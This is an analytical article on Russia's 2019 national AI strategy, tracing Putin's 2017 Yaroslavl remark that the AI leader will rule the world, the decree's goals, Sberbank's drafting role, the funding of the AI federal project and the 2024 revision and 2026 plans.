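# Russia's 2019 National AI Strategy and Putin's 2017 "ruler of the world" remark

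## What Putin said in 2017 and how it was tied to the 2019 strategy

The National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 is the Russian state's main policy statement on artificial intelligence (AI). President Vladimir Putin approved it on 10 October 2019 by signing Decree No. 490, which also ordered the government to carry it out. On 1 September 2017, he had told schoolchildren that whoever becomes the leader in AI will become the ruler of the world. Writers on the subject often present the strategy as the policy by which Russia acted on that remark, an account referred to here as the follow-through claim.

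Russia sets AI policy through presidential decrees, national programmes and federal projects. A presidential decree is a binding order that the president signs without a vote in parliament, and it may not contradict the constitution or federal law. A national programme is a government plan for a whole field over several years, with goals, deadlines and a budget. From 2019 the government organised its AI spending under the Digital Economy national programme. A federal project is a component of a national programme, with its own managers, money and numerical targets. A decree can announce a goal well before any project funds it. The government approved the AI federal project in August 2020, ten months after the decree on AI strategy.

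### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, Putin gave a talk to pupils in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow. The date is Knowledge Day in Russia, when the school year begins and pupils often get a general talk instead of ordinary classes. Putin's talk was a "national open lesson" for broadcast to schools around the country, titled "Russia Focused on the Future".

The lesson was about careers. RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017), a notice from the same day, links it to a vocational forum where staff of large Russian enterprises were to help talented schoolchildren choose a career. The enterprises included the space corporation Roskosmos, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre. The Kremlin expected more than a million children to watch online. The state-funded broadcaster RT later reported that the audience had passed a million and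 that 16,000 schools had taken part, citing the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta for the number of schools.

The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives Putin's opening remarks in English, and the news digest Johnson's Russia List reproduced the text. Putin congratulated the pupils, praised a thousand years of Russian history, and told them that choosing a profession was now the important step. He listed space exploration, new energy sources, transport, biology, and cognitive science as promising fields. He did not list AI, and the term does not appear in the text.

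Putin twice admitted that Russia was behind. He told the children that in some countries technology and modern administrative tools are "much more effective than ours". A little later he returned to the point and said that Russia had to make "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty and improve people's lives. He took care to say that he meant competitors, not enemies. These admissions came before his sentence about ruling the world and make it harder to read that sentence as a boast.

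Some observers in Moscow saw the lecture mainly as domestic politics. Sherwin (2017), in *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, noted that regional elections were days away and a presidential election six months off, and that many young Russians had joined anti-corruption protests that spring. Alexander Baunov of the Carnegie think tank's Moscow office told her before the lecture that it was "of course" part of the campaign. Her article quotes the passage about other countries' better technology but does not mention AI, although people now remember the lecture for Putin's sentence about it.

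### The wording and its sources

The English version that most people know is from RT's *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'*. In that translation, Putin called AI the future of all humankind as well as of Russia, and said it brought colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere," he told the children, "will become the ruler of the world." He added that he would not like to see anyone monopolise the field, and that if Russia became a leader in it, it would share its know-how with the entire world, as it does with nuclear technology.

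Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence...* (2017) has a different translation of the same passage. There the leader "will be" the ruler of the world, and it would be "strongly undesirable" for someone to win a monopoly position. The agency also reported a prediction that RT left out: drones would fight future wars, and a side whose drones had lost to the enemy's would have no choice but to surrender. (The copy on the Fox News site carries the date 19 September, which has the potential to mislead, since the text speaks only of "Friday". Another newspaper's copy, Associated Press' *Putin* (2017), has the right date, 1 September.)

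A third report, from Gant News, describes the threats as difficult "to foresee today" and says Putin hoped to keep a monopoly out of any particular "pair of hands". Its version of the "ruler" sentence matches RT's word for word, however, so it may not be a separate translation. At least two translations of the sentence, RT's and the Associated Press's, do appear independent, and they agree on its meaning. Russian outlets that recall the remark use the noun *vlastelin* for "ruler", a bookish word that also translates "lord" in the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*.

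The Kremlin's English text, headed "Opening remarks", does not include the sentence about AI. It ends with Putin wishing the children all the best and would take about ten minutes to read aloud, whereas Sherwin reported a half-hour "main lecture" followed by questions from the pupils. Putin must therefore have made the remark in a part of the session that this text does not cover. Whether the Kremlin published a transcript of that part, in Russian or English, is unconfirmed.

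The evidence for the remark is three press reports of a live broadcast, none of which identifies a transcript or recording as the source of its quotations. This makes them weak evidence for an argument about a single word, such as whether Putin meant a country, a company or a person by "whoever", but it is no reason to doubt that he made the remark. He spoke to a huge audience, RT is a Russian state outlet, and he has since referred to the statement as his.

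Putin's promise to share AI "the same way" as nuclear technology could mean selling it on similar terms. Rosatom builds nuclear power stations for foreign customers, and the Russian state often lends them the money. Selling AI like this would be profitable for a country that led the field, and would tie the buyers to Russian suppliers. Putin's dislike of monopoly is easier to believe, because a country that has just admitted to being behind has good reason to dislike one.

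### How people read it at the time

Foreign coverage soon separated the sentence from the lesson in which Putin said it. CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017) excerpts a WIRED article about a new arms race between superpowers, which joked that Russian students had started the year with "tips on planetary domination". TWZ's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* placed the sentence in the debate over autonomous weapons and "killer robots". Putin's prediction about drones gave that reading some support. In May 2018, an article in the Texas National Security Review, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, opened by crediting Putin with bringing AI out of the laboratories and "to the forefront of international politics".

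Within three days, Meyer (2017) corrected some of the coverage in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, an article in the business magazine Fortune. Meyer complained that "more excitable outlets" had Putin saying that Russia would use AI to take over the world. This was "not quite what he said", Meyer wrote, pointing to Putin's lines about monopoly and about sharing know-how. Meyer compared the worry about monopoly with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who feared that whoever first built a superintelligent system might leave every rival behind.

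Samuel Bendett, a Russia specialist at the American Foreign Policy Council, concluded that Putin's remark was "a recognition of Russia's current place" in the AI race, and of the need for government, business and the military to gather resources (*In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, 2018). In response to observers who had guessed that Putin was hinting at secret breakthroughs, he pointed to Russia's low spending. He put Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at probably around 700 million roubles ($12.5 million), while American and Chinese companies were spending billions. Even if private investment rose to the 28 billion roubles ($500 million) expected by 2020, it would be a fraction of the world total.

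Spending figures cannshow what Putin was thinking, and a leader may bluff even when the field is poorly funded. But Bendett's reading, unlike the secret-breakthrough one, fits what Putin had told the same children earlier that day about other countries' technology.

A contributor to a London School of Economics blog offered a gentler interpretation, suggesting that Putin might have been talking about the benefits of AI to business and society, and that the coming "rulers" were new business and social leaders. It is hard to find support for this in the lesson, where Putin's theme was competition between countries, which he tied to sovereignty.

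### From the remark to the strategy

A year and a half before the strategy, Bendett's article made an early version of the claim that Russia followed through on Putin's remark. He read the remark as a call to gather resources, wrote that this was "already beginning to happen", and listed government projects, many of them under the Ministry of Defence. But one of his examples, a research project on AI and data analysis led by a military-related corporation and involving more than 30 private companies, was three years old by then and had started before Putin spoke in Yaroslavl.

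*Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race*, an opinion piece in the independent Russian newspaper The Moscow Times, opens with the remark. It moves through "much talk of the importance of AI to the future" to the Kremlin's release of a national strategy in 2019, with 66 billion roubles ($1.02 billion) of federal investment. It then explains that Russia fell behind anyway because of the invasion of Ukraine, sanctions, the loss of chips and the flight of skilled people. The piece never argues that the remark led to the strategy, but the order of its paragraphs suggests that it did.

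The newspaper lists the piece under October 2025, but it almost certainly dates from 2023, because the author counts "six years" from the 2017 remark and compares Russian chatbots with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Its account of how far Russia lags therefore describes that year. Its quotation, "Whoever leads in AI will rule the world", is RT's headline, not RT's translation of what Putin said. The piece also attributes the funding to the strategy itself, although the money came through the separate federal project.

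The remark has also continued to circulate without any connection to policy. In July 2026 the technology site TechRadar ran it as a quote of the day. In the subheading of *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) writes that Putin has "long seen AI as the pathway to dominance" but does not mention his objection to monopoly.

Putin discussed both the remark and the strategy in a speech at the AI Journey conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026. Shilova's *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное* (2026), in the newspaper Izvestia, reports that he proposed updating the strategy to run to 2036. News outlets disagreed about whether he repeated the 2017 remark or revised it. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reports that he repeated the warning that leaders in AI will become rulers of the world, and added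 that he had said so "10 years ago", although it had been nine. *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), from the business outlet RBC, reports that he revised it, saying that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, which requires people and autonomous systems to work together. A Turkish report, Haberler's *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi* (2026), agrees with RBC. All three accounts could be right if Putin first recalled the remark and then qualified it.

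The follow-through claim packs four assertions together, and they need different evidence.

- The strategy came after the remark. The dates settle this: 25 months separate them.
- The remark caused the strategy. Here the order of events is not enough, because both could have sprung from an interest in AI that was already there. Six weeks before Yaroslavl, Putin answered a student's question about biotechnology by calling it a key area of development "along with digital technologies and artificial intelligence"; the exchange is in the Kremlin's *Meeting with students from Sirius Educational Centre* (2017). He also repeated the remark in May 2019, a few months before he signed the decree. Evidence of a cause would be an instruction, a draft or a participant's account that leads from the words to the document.
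- The content of the strategy carries out the remark. Much depends on how much of the remark one counts. The famous sentence alone would lead a reader to expect a bid for world leadership. With the lines about monopoly and the admission of backwardness restored, a plan to catch up and avoid dependence on others would fit just as well.
- The resources matched the ambition. Bendett's $12.5 million a year is a rough starting point for 2018. The test is how much money followed, when it arrived, and whether the state or someone else supplied it.

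## What Decree No. 490 set out and what became of its goals

Decree No. 490 fits on a page, and the strategy that came with it has 59 numbered paragraphs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, translated both in full in *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019).

Putin ordered the government to amend the Digital Economy programme and approve an AI federal project by 15 December 2019, to report to him on progress every year, and to set aside money for the decree in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030. The government was about eight months late with the project. The Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, an analysis dated 5 August 2020, still describes it as a proposal. The decree did not require the government to publish its annual reports, which makes progress hard for outsiders to follow.

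### Goals and milestones

Paragraph 5 defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, achieve results "at least comparable" to those of human intellectual work. The set includes communications infrastructure and data-handling procedures as well as software. The definition is broad enough that a data centre can count as part of AI, but read literally, it excludes a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes than a human typist.

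The overall goals, set out in paragraph 23, are a better quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy, "including leading positions the world over" in AI. Paragraph 24 breaks them down into six objectives, most of which have separate milestones for 2024 and 2030.

| Objective | By 2024 | By 2030 | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A significant increase in AI papers and their citations, in registered inventions and similar results, and in their practical use | None | 33 |
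| Software | A substantive increase in Russian work on open-source AI libraries, some of them in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the world market | 35, 36 |
| Data | Datasets on public platforms, available to Russian organisations | Enough datasets for "all urgent objectives" in AI | 40, 41 |
| Hardware | High-performance data centres; Russian microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones | Wide use of Russian chips at home and abroad; data centres that run on them; new computer architectures | 43, 44 |
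| Skilled people | Significantly more people with AI expertise; pay and conditions that attract specialists | World-class courses; leading universities; no shortage of specialists | 46, 47 |
| Regulation | The legal conditions for carrying out the strategy | A flexible legal system that protects the public and stimulates AI | 50, 51 |

None of these milestones has a figure attached. The text does not specify how many more papers would make a "significant increase" or what the starting point is. Paragraphs 27 and 28 name some indicators, such as the number of organisations that use AI, but give only the direction in which they should move. Under paragraph 56, the government was to draw up a later action plan with a list of indicators, a method for calculating each one, and target values for 2024 and 2030, but the paragraph sets no deadline for the plan.

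Paragraph 55 of the strategy lists sources of funding, from the state budget to private investors, but gives no amounts. The only sums of money in the document describe the world economy, such as a global AI market of $21.5 billion in 2018. The strategy also does not name any company, not even Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that coordinated the drafting.

### Two figures that are not in the text

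Writers often credit the strategy with two numerical targets that it does not contain. One is a 50 per cent rise in the number of organisations engaged in technological innovation. The Carnegie Endowment lists this among the strategy's key priorities, along with a high-performance export sector, chiefly in manufacturing and agriculture.

Both items come from Decree No. 204 of 7 May 2018, in which Putin set national goals for the whole economy to 2024. The mix-up probably arose because paragraph 20 of the strategy ties its priorities to that decree. The figure's meaning also changed, as the 2018 goal was for innovating organisations to make up 50 per cent of all organisations, not for their number to grow by 50 per cent.

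The other target is a rise in Russia's share of the world AI market from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. Paragraph 12 expresses only the hope that Russian technology will "occupy a significant share of the global market". The source of the two percentages is unconfirmed. The drafters left such numbers to later plans, so plausible sources are the AI federal project and the AI roadmap, a separate costed plan from October 2019.

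### Strong AI, sovereignty and defence

"Strong AI" is the strategy's term for artificial general intelligence, a system that can think, adapt and solve varied problems as a person does. Paragraph 9 contrasts it with the machine learning of 2019, which could handle only narrow tasks. The strategy describes strong AI as a complex scientific problem whose solution would bring harm as well as benefits, because of the social changes that would come with it.

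Paragraph 30 makes strong AI an aim of basic research and gives three priorities: algorithms modelled on biological decision-making, including that of a bee swarm or an ant hill; systems that teach themselves; and systems that break hard tasks into parts. Paragraph 31 directs state support, mainly through existing funding channels, towards Russian leadership in "prospective" methods, the category that includes strong AI. Neither paragraph sets a date for these aims. The strategy also lists learning from very small amounts of data among the prospective methods, but it does not mention training very large networks on huge amounts of text, the approach that soon produced the most capable systems.

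Anyone who carries out the strategy must observe the seven principles in paragraph 19. These cover human rights (including the right to work), security, transparency, technological sovereignty, close links between research and industry, thrift, and competition between Russian organisations. Technological sovereignty means ensuring the "necessary level" of Russian self-sufficiency, partly through the predominant use of domestic technology. The Russian word translated as "self-sufficiency", *samostoyatelnost* in Moscow State University's copy of the text, is closer to "independence". The strategy was not a plan to cut Russia off, since it also provided for international research exchanges, open-source work with foreigners, and the recruitment of specialists from abroad.

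The security principle prohibits using AI to intentionally harm people or companies. Read literally, it would rule out most weapons that use AI, but the principles apply to the implementation of the strategy, and the text includes no penalty for breaking them and no body to enforce them. Russian diplomats continued to oppose a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2020, so the government evidently did not treat the principle as a limit on its armed forces.

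The strategy contains almost nothing on defence. Paragraph 23 lists national security as a goal but sets no milestone for it. Paragraph 49 allows the state to delegate some decisions to AI systems, except in functions that protect the public and the nation, and commits the state to removing barriers to exporting "civilian" AI products. The text does not mention the armed forces, weapons or the Ministry of Defence. Work on military AI went through separate channels, many of them secret. In April 2020, for example, the ministry announced a closed tender worth up to 388 million roubles ($5.3 million) for research on neural networks for military systems.

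### What happened by 2024

Paragraph 43 set a goal of Russian microprocessors "not inferior to their global equivalents" in speed and energy efficiency. Russia missed it by a wide margin. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the country's two best-known processor lines, Elbrus and Baikal, from Russian designs. In 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sberbank's engineers rejected Elbrus servers after comparing them with Intel ones, complaining that they had too few cores and that their memory was too small and slow.

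TSMC stopped supplying Russia after the invasion in February 2022. That left Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker, which mass-produced chips at about 90 nanometres or coarser. TSMC had been producing chips at 5 nanometres since 2020, and finer circuits generally allow faster chips that use less power. Sanctions made the failure worse, but Sberbank's tests suggest that Russia was not on course to meet the goal even without them. Elbrus and Baikal were also general-purpose processors, and no Russian company had a competitive equivalent of the graphics processors that developers use to train large models.

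Russia did better with data centres, the other half of the hardware milestone. In late 2019, Sberbank launched Christofari, a supercomputer with an effective performance of about 6.7 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), which made it the 29th most powerful in the world at the time. It ran on chips from the American company Nvidia, and it started operating so soon after the decree that the strategy can have contributed little to it. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2020 that Russia had three of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, compared with 228 in China and 117 in the United States.

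Paragraph 46 required Russia to be an appealing place for specialists to work by 2024, but many left. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, roughly a tenth of the workforce of IT companies. His figure does not separate out AI specialists. Because universities were training new ones, the total number with AI skills may still have grown, but it is much harder to argue that Russia had become more attractive to them.

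The case for success is strongest in regulation. In March 2020 the government extended trials of driverless cars from Moscow and Tatarstan to eleven more regions. Later that year parliament passed a law for a five-year AI experiment in Moscow and another that let companies test new technology under relaxed rules. People can disagree about whether these were all "the legal conditions" that paragraph 50 required. The research, software and data milestones are even harder to assess. Russian researchers published papers and released datasets, but there is no baseline or target to measure them against.

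### The 2024 revision

Under paragraph 59, the president was to amend the strategy every three years, so the first revision was due in October 2022. Putin announced it at an AI conference in Moscow on 24 November 2023, where he argued that Russia had to prevent a Western monopoly in the field, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly* (2023) reports. He signed the amendments as Decree No. 124 on 15 February 2024, 16 months late.

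The revised strategy keeps the 2030 horizon and adds definitions of large generative models and foundation models, which the 2019 text lacks. It also contains what the original had left out, numerical indicators with a starting value:

| Indicator | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales of AI development services | 12 billion roubles | 60 billion roubles |
| Organisations' annual spending on AI | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles |
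| University graduates in AI per year | about 3,000 | 15,500 |
| Combined power of Russian supercomputers | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop |
| Workers with skills in using AI | 5% | 80% |
| Citizens who trust AI | 55% | 80% |

These targets are much easier to check than a "significant increase", though some are modest by world standards. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach one exaflop in the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers use, and by late 2024 a single American data centre held 100,000 of them. In the high-precision arithmetic used for traditional supercomputer rankings, the target would require perhaps 15 to 30 times as many chips, still far fewer than that data centre held.

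The strategy also forecast that AI would add a cumulative 11.2 trillion roubles to Russia's gross domestic product by 2030, about a fifteenth of the country's 2023 output. Unlike the number of graduates, AI's contribution can only be estimated, even after 2030, because calculating it requires a guess about how the economy would have grown without AI.

The 2024 revision describes Russia's difficulties more openly. The 2019 strategy listed national strengths, such as mathematics teaching, success in student Olympiads and good internet access, and mentioned backwardness mainly as something that would follow if Russia neglected AI. The 2024 text lists obstacles: a shortage of computing power, too few domestic AI products, a lack of highly qualified specialists, little use of AI in public administration, and legal barriers. Most of these fall under objectives whose first milestones were due that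 year.

### The presidential commission and the plan to 2036

Paragraph 53 of the 2019 strategy gave the job of coordinating it to a government commission on digital development. On 19 November 2025 Putin told the government and his own administration to set up a headquarters for the AI industry. An analytical centre already existed under the digital ministry, but he said it lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry, according to the law firm KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025).

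As a result, Putin created a presidential commission by decree in February 2026. According to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, it coordinates federal bodies, the regions and the central bank, and draws up measures to secure Russia's "technological leadership" in AI. Those measures are to cover foundation models, computing capacity, sufficient electricity, and electronic components, although Russian processors were supposed to have caught up two years earlier.

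Alongside the commission, the government worked on a national plan for introducing AI across the economy. In September 2026 a government subcommittee discussed indicators for 2027 to 2030, with target values and named officials responsible for them. Самусенко (2026) writes in *Григоренко: Национальный план по ИИ задает подход к внедрению технологии в РФ* that the purpose is to judge AI by its effect on industries and regions as well as by the number of pilot projects.

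The plan has about 170 measures. On 8 October, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said he expected it to be adopted within a month, and that this had to happen in 2026 because officials were already drawing up budgets based on it (Верпета, 2026, *Григоренко заявил, что нацплан по внедрению ИИ примут до конца месяца*). It was still a draft on 24 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced that it was ready.

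Two days later, at Sberbank's annual AI conference, Putin proposed approving the plan and updating the strategy. *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (Балакирев, 2026) quotes him as referring to a national strategy "designed to 2036", as if one already existed, although the 2019 strategy and its 2024 revision both run to 2030. He most likely meant that the new version will run to 2036, the year to which Russia's general national development goals now extend. As of early December 2026, the new version was still a proposal, with no published text.

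Putin wanted the update to build on his point about people and autonomous systems working together, with managers reorganising production around it. 栾 (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua that draws on the Kremlin's website, gives his four demands for supporting Russian models:

- Digitise large amounts of reliable data and train domestic models on them.
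- Add a screen to every mobile operating system used in Russia on which people can choose an AI model or agent, with Russian ones among the options.
- Create conditions that speed up the use of domestic models, so that investing in them pays.
- Use AI more widely in scientific research and in the state's advanced technology projects.

He also proposed that the state and private investors work together to build data centres and connect them to the grid quickly, and he asked for rules defining which actions an AI agent may not take without human control. The demand for data continues an objective from 2019. The choice screen is a newer kind of measure because it uses the state's power over foreign phone software to win users for Russian products. It would provide a practical way to apply the principle of technological sovereignty, which the 2019 text lacks.

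### Russia's standing

In November 2026, Mishustin said that Russia has the whole technological chain it needs to create its own world-class AI models (Мамров, 2026, *В России подготовили национальный план по внедрению искусственного интеллекта*). This is hard to reconcile with the presidential commission's task of securing electronic components and computing capacity. Russian companies can certainly train models, but the chain he described would have to include advanced chips, which Russia has not shown it can make.

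Outside assessments are lower. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, a British ranking, put Russia 31st of 83 countries in 2024, behind the United States, China, India and Brazil. Such rankings depend heavily on how their compilers weigh investment, talent and research, and this one is two years old. Still, it fits the Carnegie Endowment's 2020 judgement that Russia had essentially no chance of catching up with the United States and China, but could become a serious player and a local leader in some areas.

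Russia has looked stronger at using AI than at inventing it. Around 2020 Microsoft found that 30 per cent of Russian companies were actively introducing AI, the highest share among the countries it studied. In September 2026 Grigorenko said that more than half of Russians use domestic AI models, which suggests a sizeable home market, whatever the models' quality. Верпета mentions a forecast that large businesses will spend up to 357 billion roubles on AI in 2027, about $4.3 billion at late-November exchange rates. The 2024 revision's target for spending by all organisations in 2030 is more than twice that.

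## Sberbank's role and the funding

Putin commissioned the strategy in January 2019 and involved Sberbank from his first instruction. The instruction followed a 15 January meeting of the supervisory board of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a state-backed body that promotes new projects in business and technology. The Kremlin published the instruction on 31 January, as Bendett reported in *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy* (2019). In it, Putin told the government to develop approaches to a strategy "with the participation of Sberbank of Russia and other interested organizations" and to submit proposals by 25 February.

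Putin ordered the strategy on 27 February and set a deadline of 15 June, according to Bendett's *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15* (2019). Sberbank's draft went to him for review that summer, and he signed the final text almost four months after the deadline.

Accounts differ on when Sberbank took charge. Bendett's *Sneak Preview* (2019) dates Putin's order to the bank to May, while *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2020) says officials gave it the job after a February instruction to the government. Both could be right if Sberbank began as one participant among several and became the lead author in the spring. The internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group and the oil company Gazprom Neft reportedly contributed, but what each of them wrote is unconfirmed.

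The draft was more ambitious than the strategy Putin signed. According to press accounts that Bendett reviewed, the draft proposed that at least half of Russian schools use AI to tailor teaching to each child, and that AI specialists earn as much as their peers in the ten leading countries. The milestones in the signed strategy have no such figures. Researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences complained that the draft defined AI incorrectly and gave imprecise directions for training teachers. Bendett also thought it contained little about private business, even though Yandex and Mail.ru had helped write it.

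### Why a bank

Sberbank had a long record in technology by 2019. It set up its own software company, SberTech, in 2011, started a venture fund for AI and financial technology in 2016, and opened Russia's largest data centre in 2017. German Gref, a former economy minister close to Putin, became its chief executive in 2007, when many Russians knew the bank for Soviet-style bureaucracy. Petrella and colleagues argue that the Kremlin saw Sberbank as proof that technology could make an old organisation efficient, and hoped that ministries and other state companies would copy it.

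They also give two political reasons for choosing Sberbank. It was loyal to the Kremlin, whereas Yandex, the obvious candidate on technical grounds, had come into open conflict with it. Some officials may also have wanted to keep AI spending away from the military and the security services.

The bank's investments are documented, but Petrella and colleagues infer the motives and cite no official or document for them. The loyalty argument is plausible, though it explains only why Yandex did not lead, since the company still helped with the strategy. The argument about the security services is weaker. When the government invited bids to draft plans for several digital technologies, subsidiaries of the state defence conglomerate Rostec applied to draft six, including those for quantum technology and big data, but none applied to draft the one for AI. If there had been a rivalry over AI money,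 at least one subsidiary should have bid, unless Rostec knew in advance that Sberbank would win.

Gref may also have wanted the job. The Carnegie Endowment describes him as one of the driving forces behind the strategy. If that is right, Sberbank had as much to do with its selection as the Kremlin did.

### Three documents

Sberbank drafted all three of the main civilian AI documents of 2019 and 2020, and writers often run them together.

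| Document | What it is | Approval | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Presidential policy to 2030 | October 2019 | No amounts |
| AI roadmap | Costed plan for five branches of AI to 2024 | October 2019 | 392 billion roubles |
| AI federal project | Budgeted project for 2021 to 2024 | August 2020 | 36.3 billion roubles, 29.4 billion of it federal |

The roadmap came from a federal project called Digital Technologies rather than from the strategy. That project covered seven fields, including robotics and 5G, and the government had state companies draft a plan for each. Decree No. 490 ordered the creation of a separate federal project for AI. Both projects came under the Digital Economy programme.

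Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy economy minister, tried to explain the arrangement in an October 2019 slide presentation. Her chart shows that the roadmap was approved in the minutes of a government commission on 1 August, so the October date probably refers to a later version or to publication. The chart also includes the government's two agreements of intent on AI, one with Sberbank and the other with the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund. A further "roadmap", for AI as a "high-technology field", was due by the end of the year. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that there was "some confusion" over Russia's instruments for developing AI, which seems fair.

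### The roadmap's money

The October 2019 version of the roadmap called for 391.7 billion roubles between 2020 and 2024. The state budget would supply 56.8 billion, or 14.5 per cent, and companies and other investors would supply the rest. Decision-support systems would get the largest share, 35 per cent, followed by computer vision at 22 per cent. Language processing and speech technology would each get 16 per cent, and advanced methods 11 per cent.

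These figures seem more likely to come from a formula than a costing. The budget's share is 14.5 per cent in all five branches, although private investors would surely find speech recognition more attractive than basic research. The five branches' shares of the total are also exact thirty-sevenths (13, 8, 6, 6 and 4), as if someone had divided the money equally among 37 items.

In February 2020, according to Petrella and colleagues, Sberbank cut the total to 244 billion roubles ($3.8 billion). The state budget was now to supply 91 billion and other sources 152 billion, of which Sberbank offered 112 billion. The total fell by 38 per cent because the new version expected less money from outside the budget. The state's contribution rose by 60 per cent, and its share of the total rose from 14.5 to 37 per cent.

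The two totals may belong to different plans. The February figure could come from the other roadmap on Tarasenko's chart, for AI as a high-technology field, which was due at about that time. The 91 billion roubles of budget money is also almost identical to the 90.5 billion that Sberbank was then requesting for the AI federal project. If they are the same money, there was no cut from 392 to 244 billion, and adding the roadmap's budget to the project's would count about 90 billion roubles twice. Actual spending under either roadmap is unconfirmed.

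### The federal project's money

In May 2019, Deputy Prime Minister Maksim Akimov told Putin that an AI federal project might cost about 90 billion roubles over six years (TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019)). Sberbank later asked for 90.5 billion roubles of federal money by 2024. In August 2020, the government approved 29.4 billion, 67.5 per cent less than Sberbank had requested. Outside sources were to add 6.9 billion, so the state would fund 81 per cent of the approved project.

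Petrella and colleagues blame the coronavirus pandemic for the budget cut. Officials denied cutting anything and called it "changing the approach to budgeting", according to ICT.Moscow's *Developers of “Artificial Intelligence” federal project reduced its budget* (2020), which cites the newspaper Kommersant.

The passport of the "Artificial Intelligence" federal project, the document that fixes its targets and budget, sets AI targets for health, farming, transport and other fields, including 5,000 driverless vehicles and AI or precision tools on a quarter of fields and livestock farms by 2024. The budget columns for these tasks contain only dashes, because the agencies were to pay from their own digital programmes. According to ICT.Moscow's *"Artificial Intelligence" federal project was approved* (2020), the health and agriculture ministries refused to approve the project. The lack of funding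 for these targets is a likely reason.

Published totals for the project vary a good deal, mostly because they cover different things.

| Federal money, billion roubles | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 90.5 | Sberbank's proposal, to 2024 |
| 29.4 | Approved passport, 2021 to 2024 |
| 22.5 | The same, without hardware |
| 16.5 | Budget for 2021 to 2023 |
| 24.1 | National AI portal, around late 2024 |

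The difference between 29.4 and 22.5 billion roubles is 6.91 billion from a separate state programme for the electronics industry, exactly the sum that the passport allots to AI hardware. Excluding the hardware money also explains the 16.5 billion figure, which Petrella and colleagues interpreted as a further cut, because the passport's remaining funding for 2021 to 2023 is 16.6 billion roubles. The yearly amounts in ICT.Moscow's *Almost $218 million will be spent on the federal project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) are also consistent with this explanation. The government's draft budget had kept to the plan the government had approved in August.

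The 24.1 billion comes from the *National strategy* page of Russia's national AI portal, which lists another 5.1 billion from outside the budget. The page advertises a forum in October 2024, so its figures are from near the end of the project. If they exclude hardware, as the budget did, the state added 1.6 billion roubles to its original 22.5 billion and spent up to 31 billion in total. If they include hardware, federal funding fell by another 18 per cent after approval. Interfax's *Adoption of AI in Russian economy nearing 20%* reports Mishustin's figure of 28 billion roubles for AI in 2021 to 2024, but he did not say what it included, so it does not show which reading is correct.

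On either reading, the state supplied between about a quarter and a third of what Sberbank had requested. All these figures are allocations. Actual spending on the project is unconfirmed, but it was probably close to the allocation in at least the last year. The Digital Economy programme as a whole spent 99.7 per cent of its 2024 budget, more than a third of it in December, according to KORUS Consulting's *"Цифровая экономика" в декабре 2024 г. добрала 35% недостающих расходов* (2025).

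An allocation of 24.1 billion roubles over four years is about 6 billion a year. That annual figure is more than eight times Bendett's 2018 estimate of all Russian domestic investment in AI, but only around $80 million at 2021 exchange rates.

### Targets and results

The project's aim changed along with its budget. In Tarasenko's slides from October 2019, when the planned cost was 111 billion roubles, the purpose included securing Russia's "international leadership" in developing and adopting AI. Annual sales of Russian AI products were to rise from 2.1 to 80.1 billion roubles by 2024, and patent applications from 245 to 1,000. The approved passport includes none of these goals. Its aim is for companies and citizens to use products based mainly on Russian AI, and its main indicators cover papers, training and government departments.

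| Indicator | 2019 | Target for 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at top AI conferences, per year | 33 | 90 | 111 |
| Specialists trained, per year | 650 | 4,241 | Unconfirmed |
| Federal agencies introducing AI | 0% | 100% | Unconfirmed |
| Developers given state support, cumulative | 0 | 1,199 | Unconfirmed |

The science ministry (Minobrnauki) reported the result for papers in *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. It also counted 165 articles in top-quartile journals, against a target of 90. Russia's h-index in AI reached 78, against a target of 56, meaning that 78 Russian papers each had at least 78 citations.

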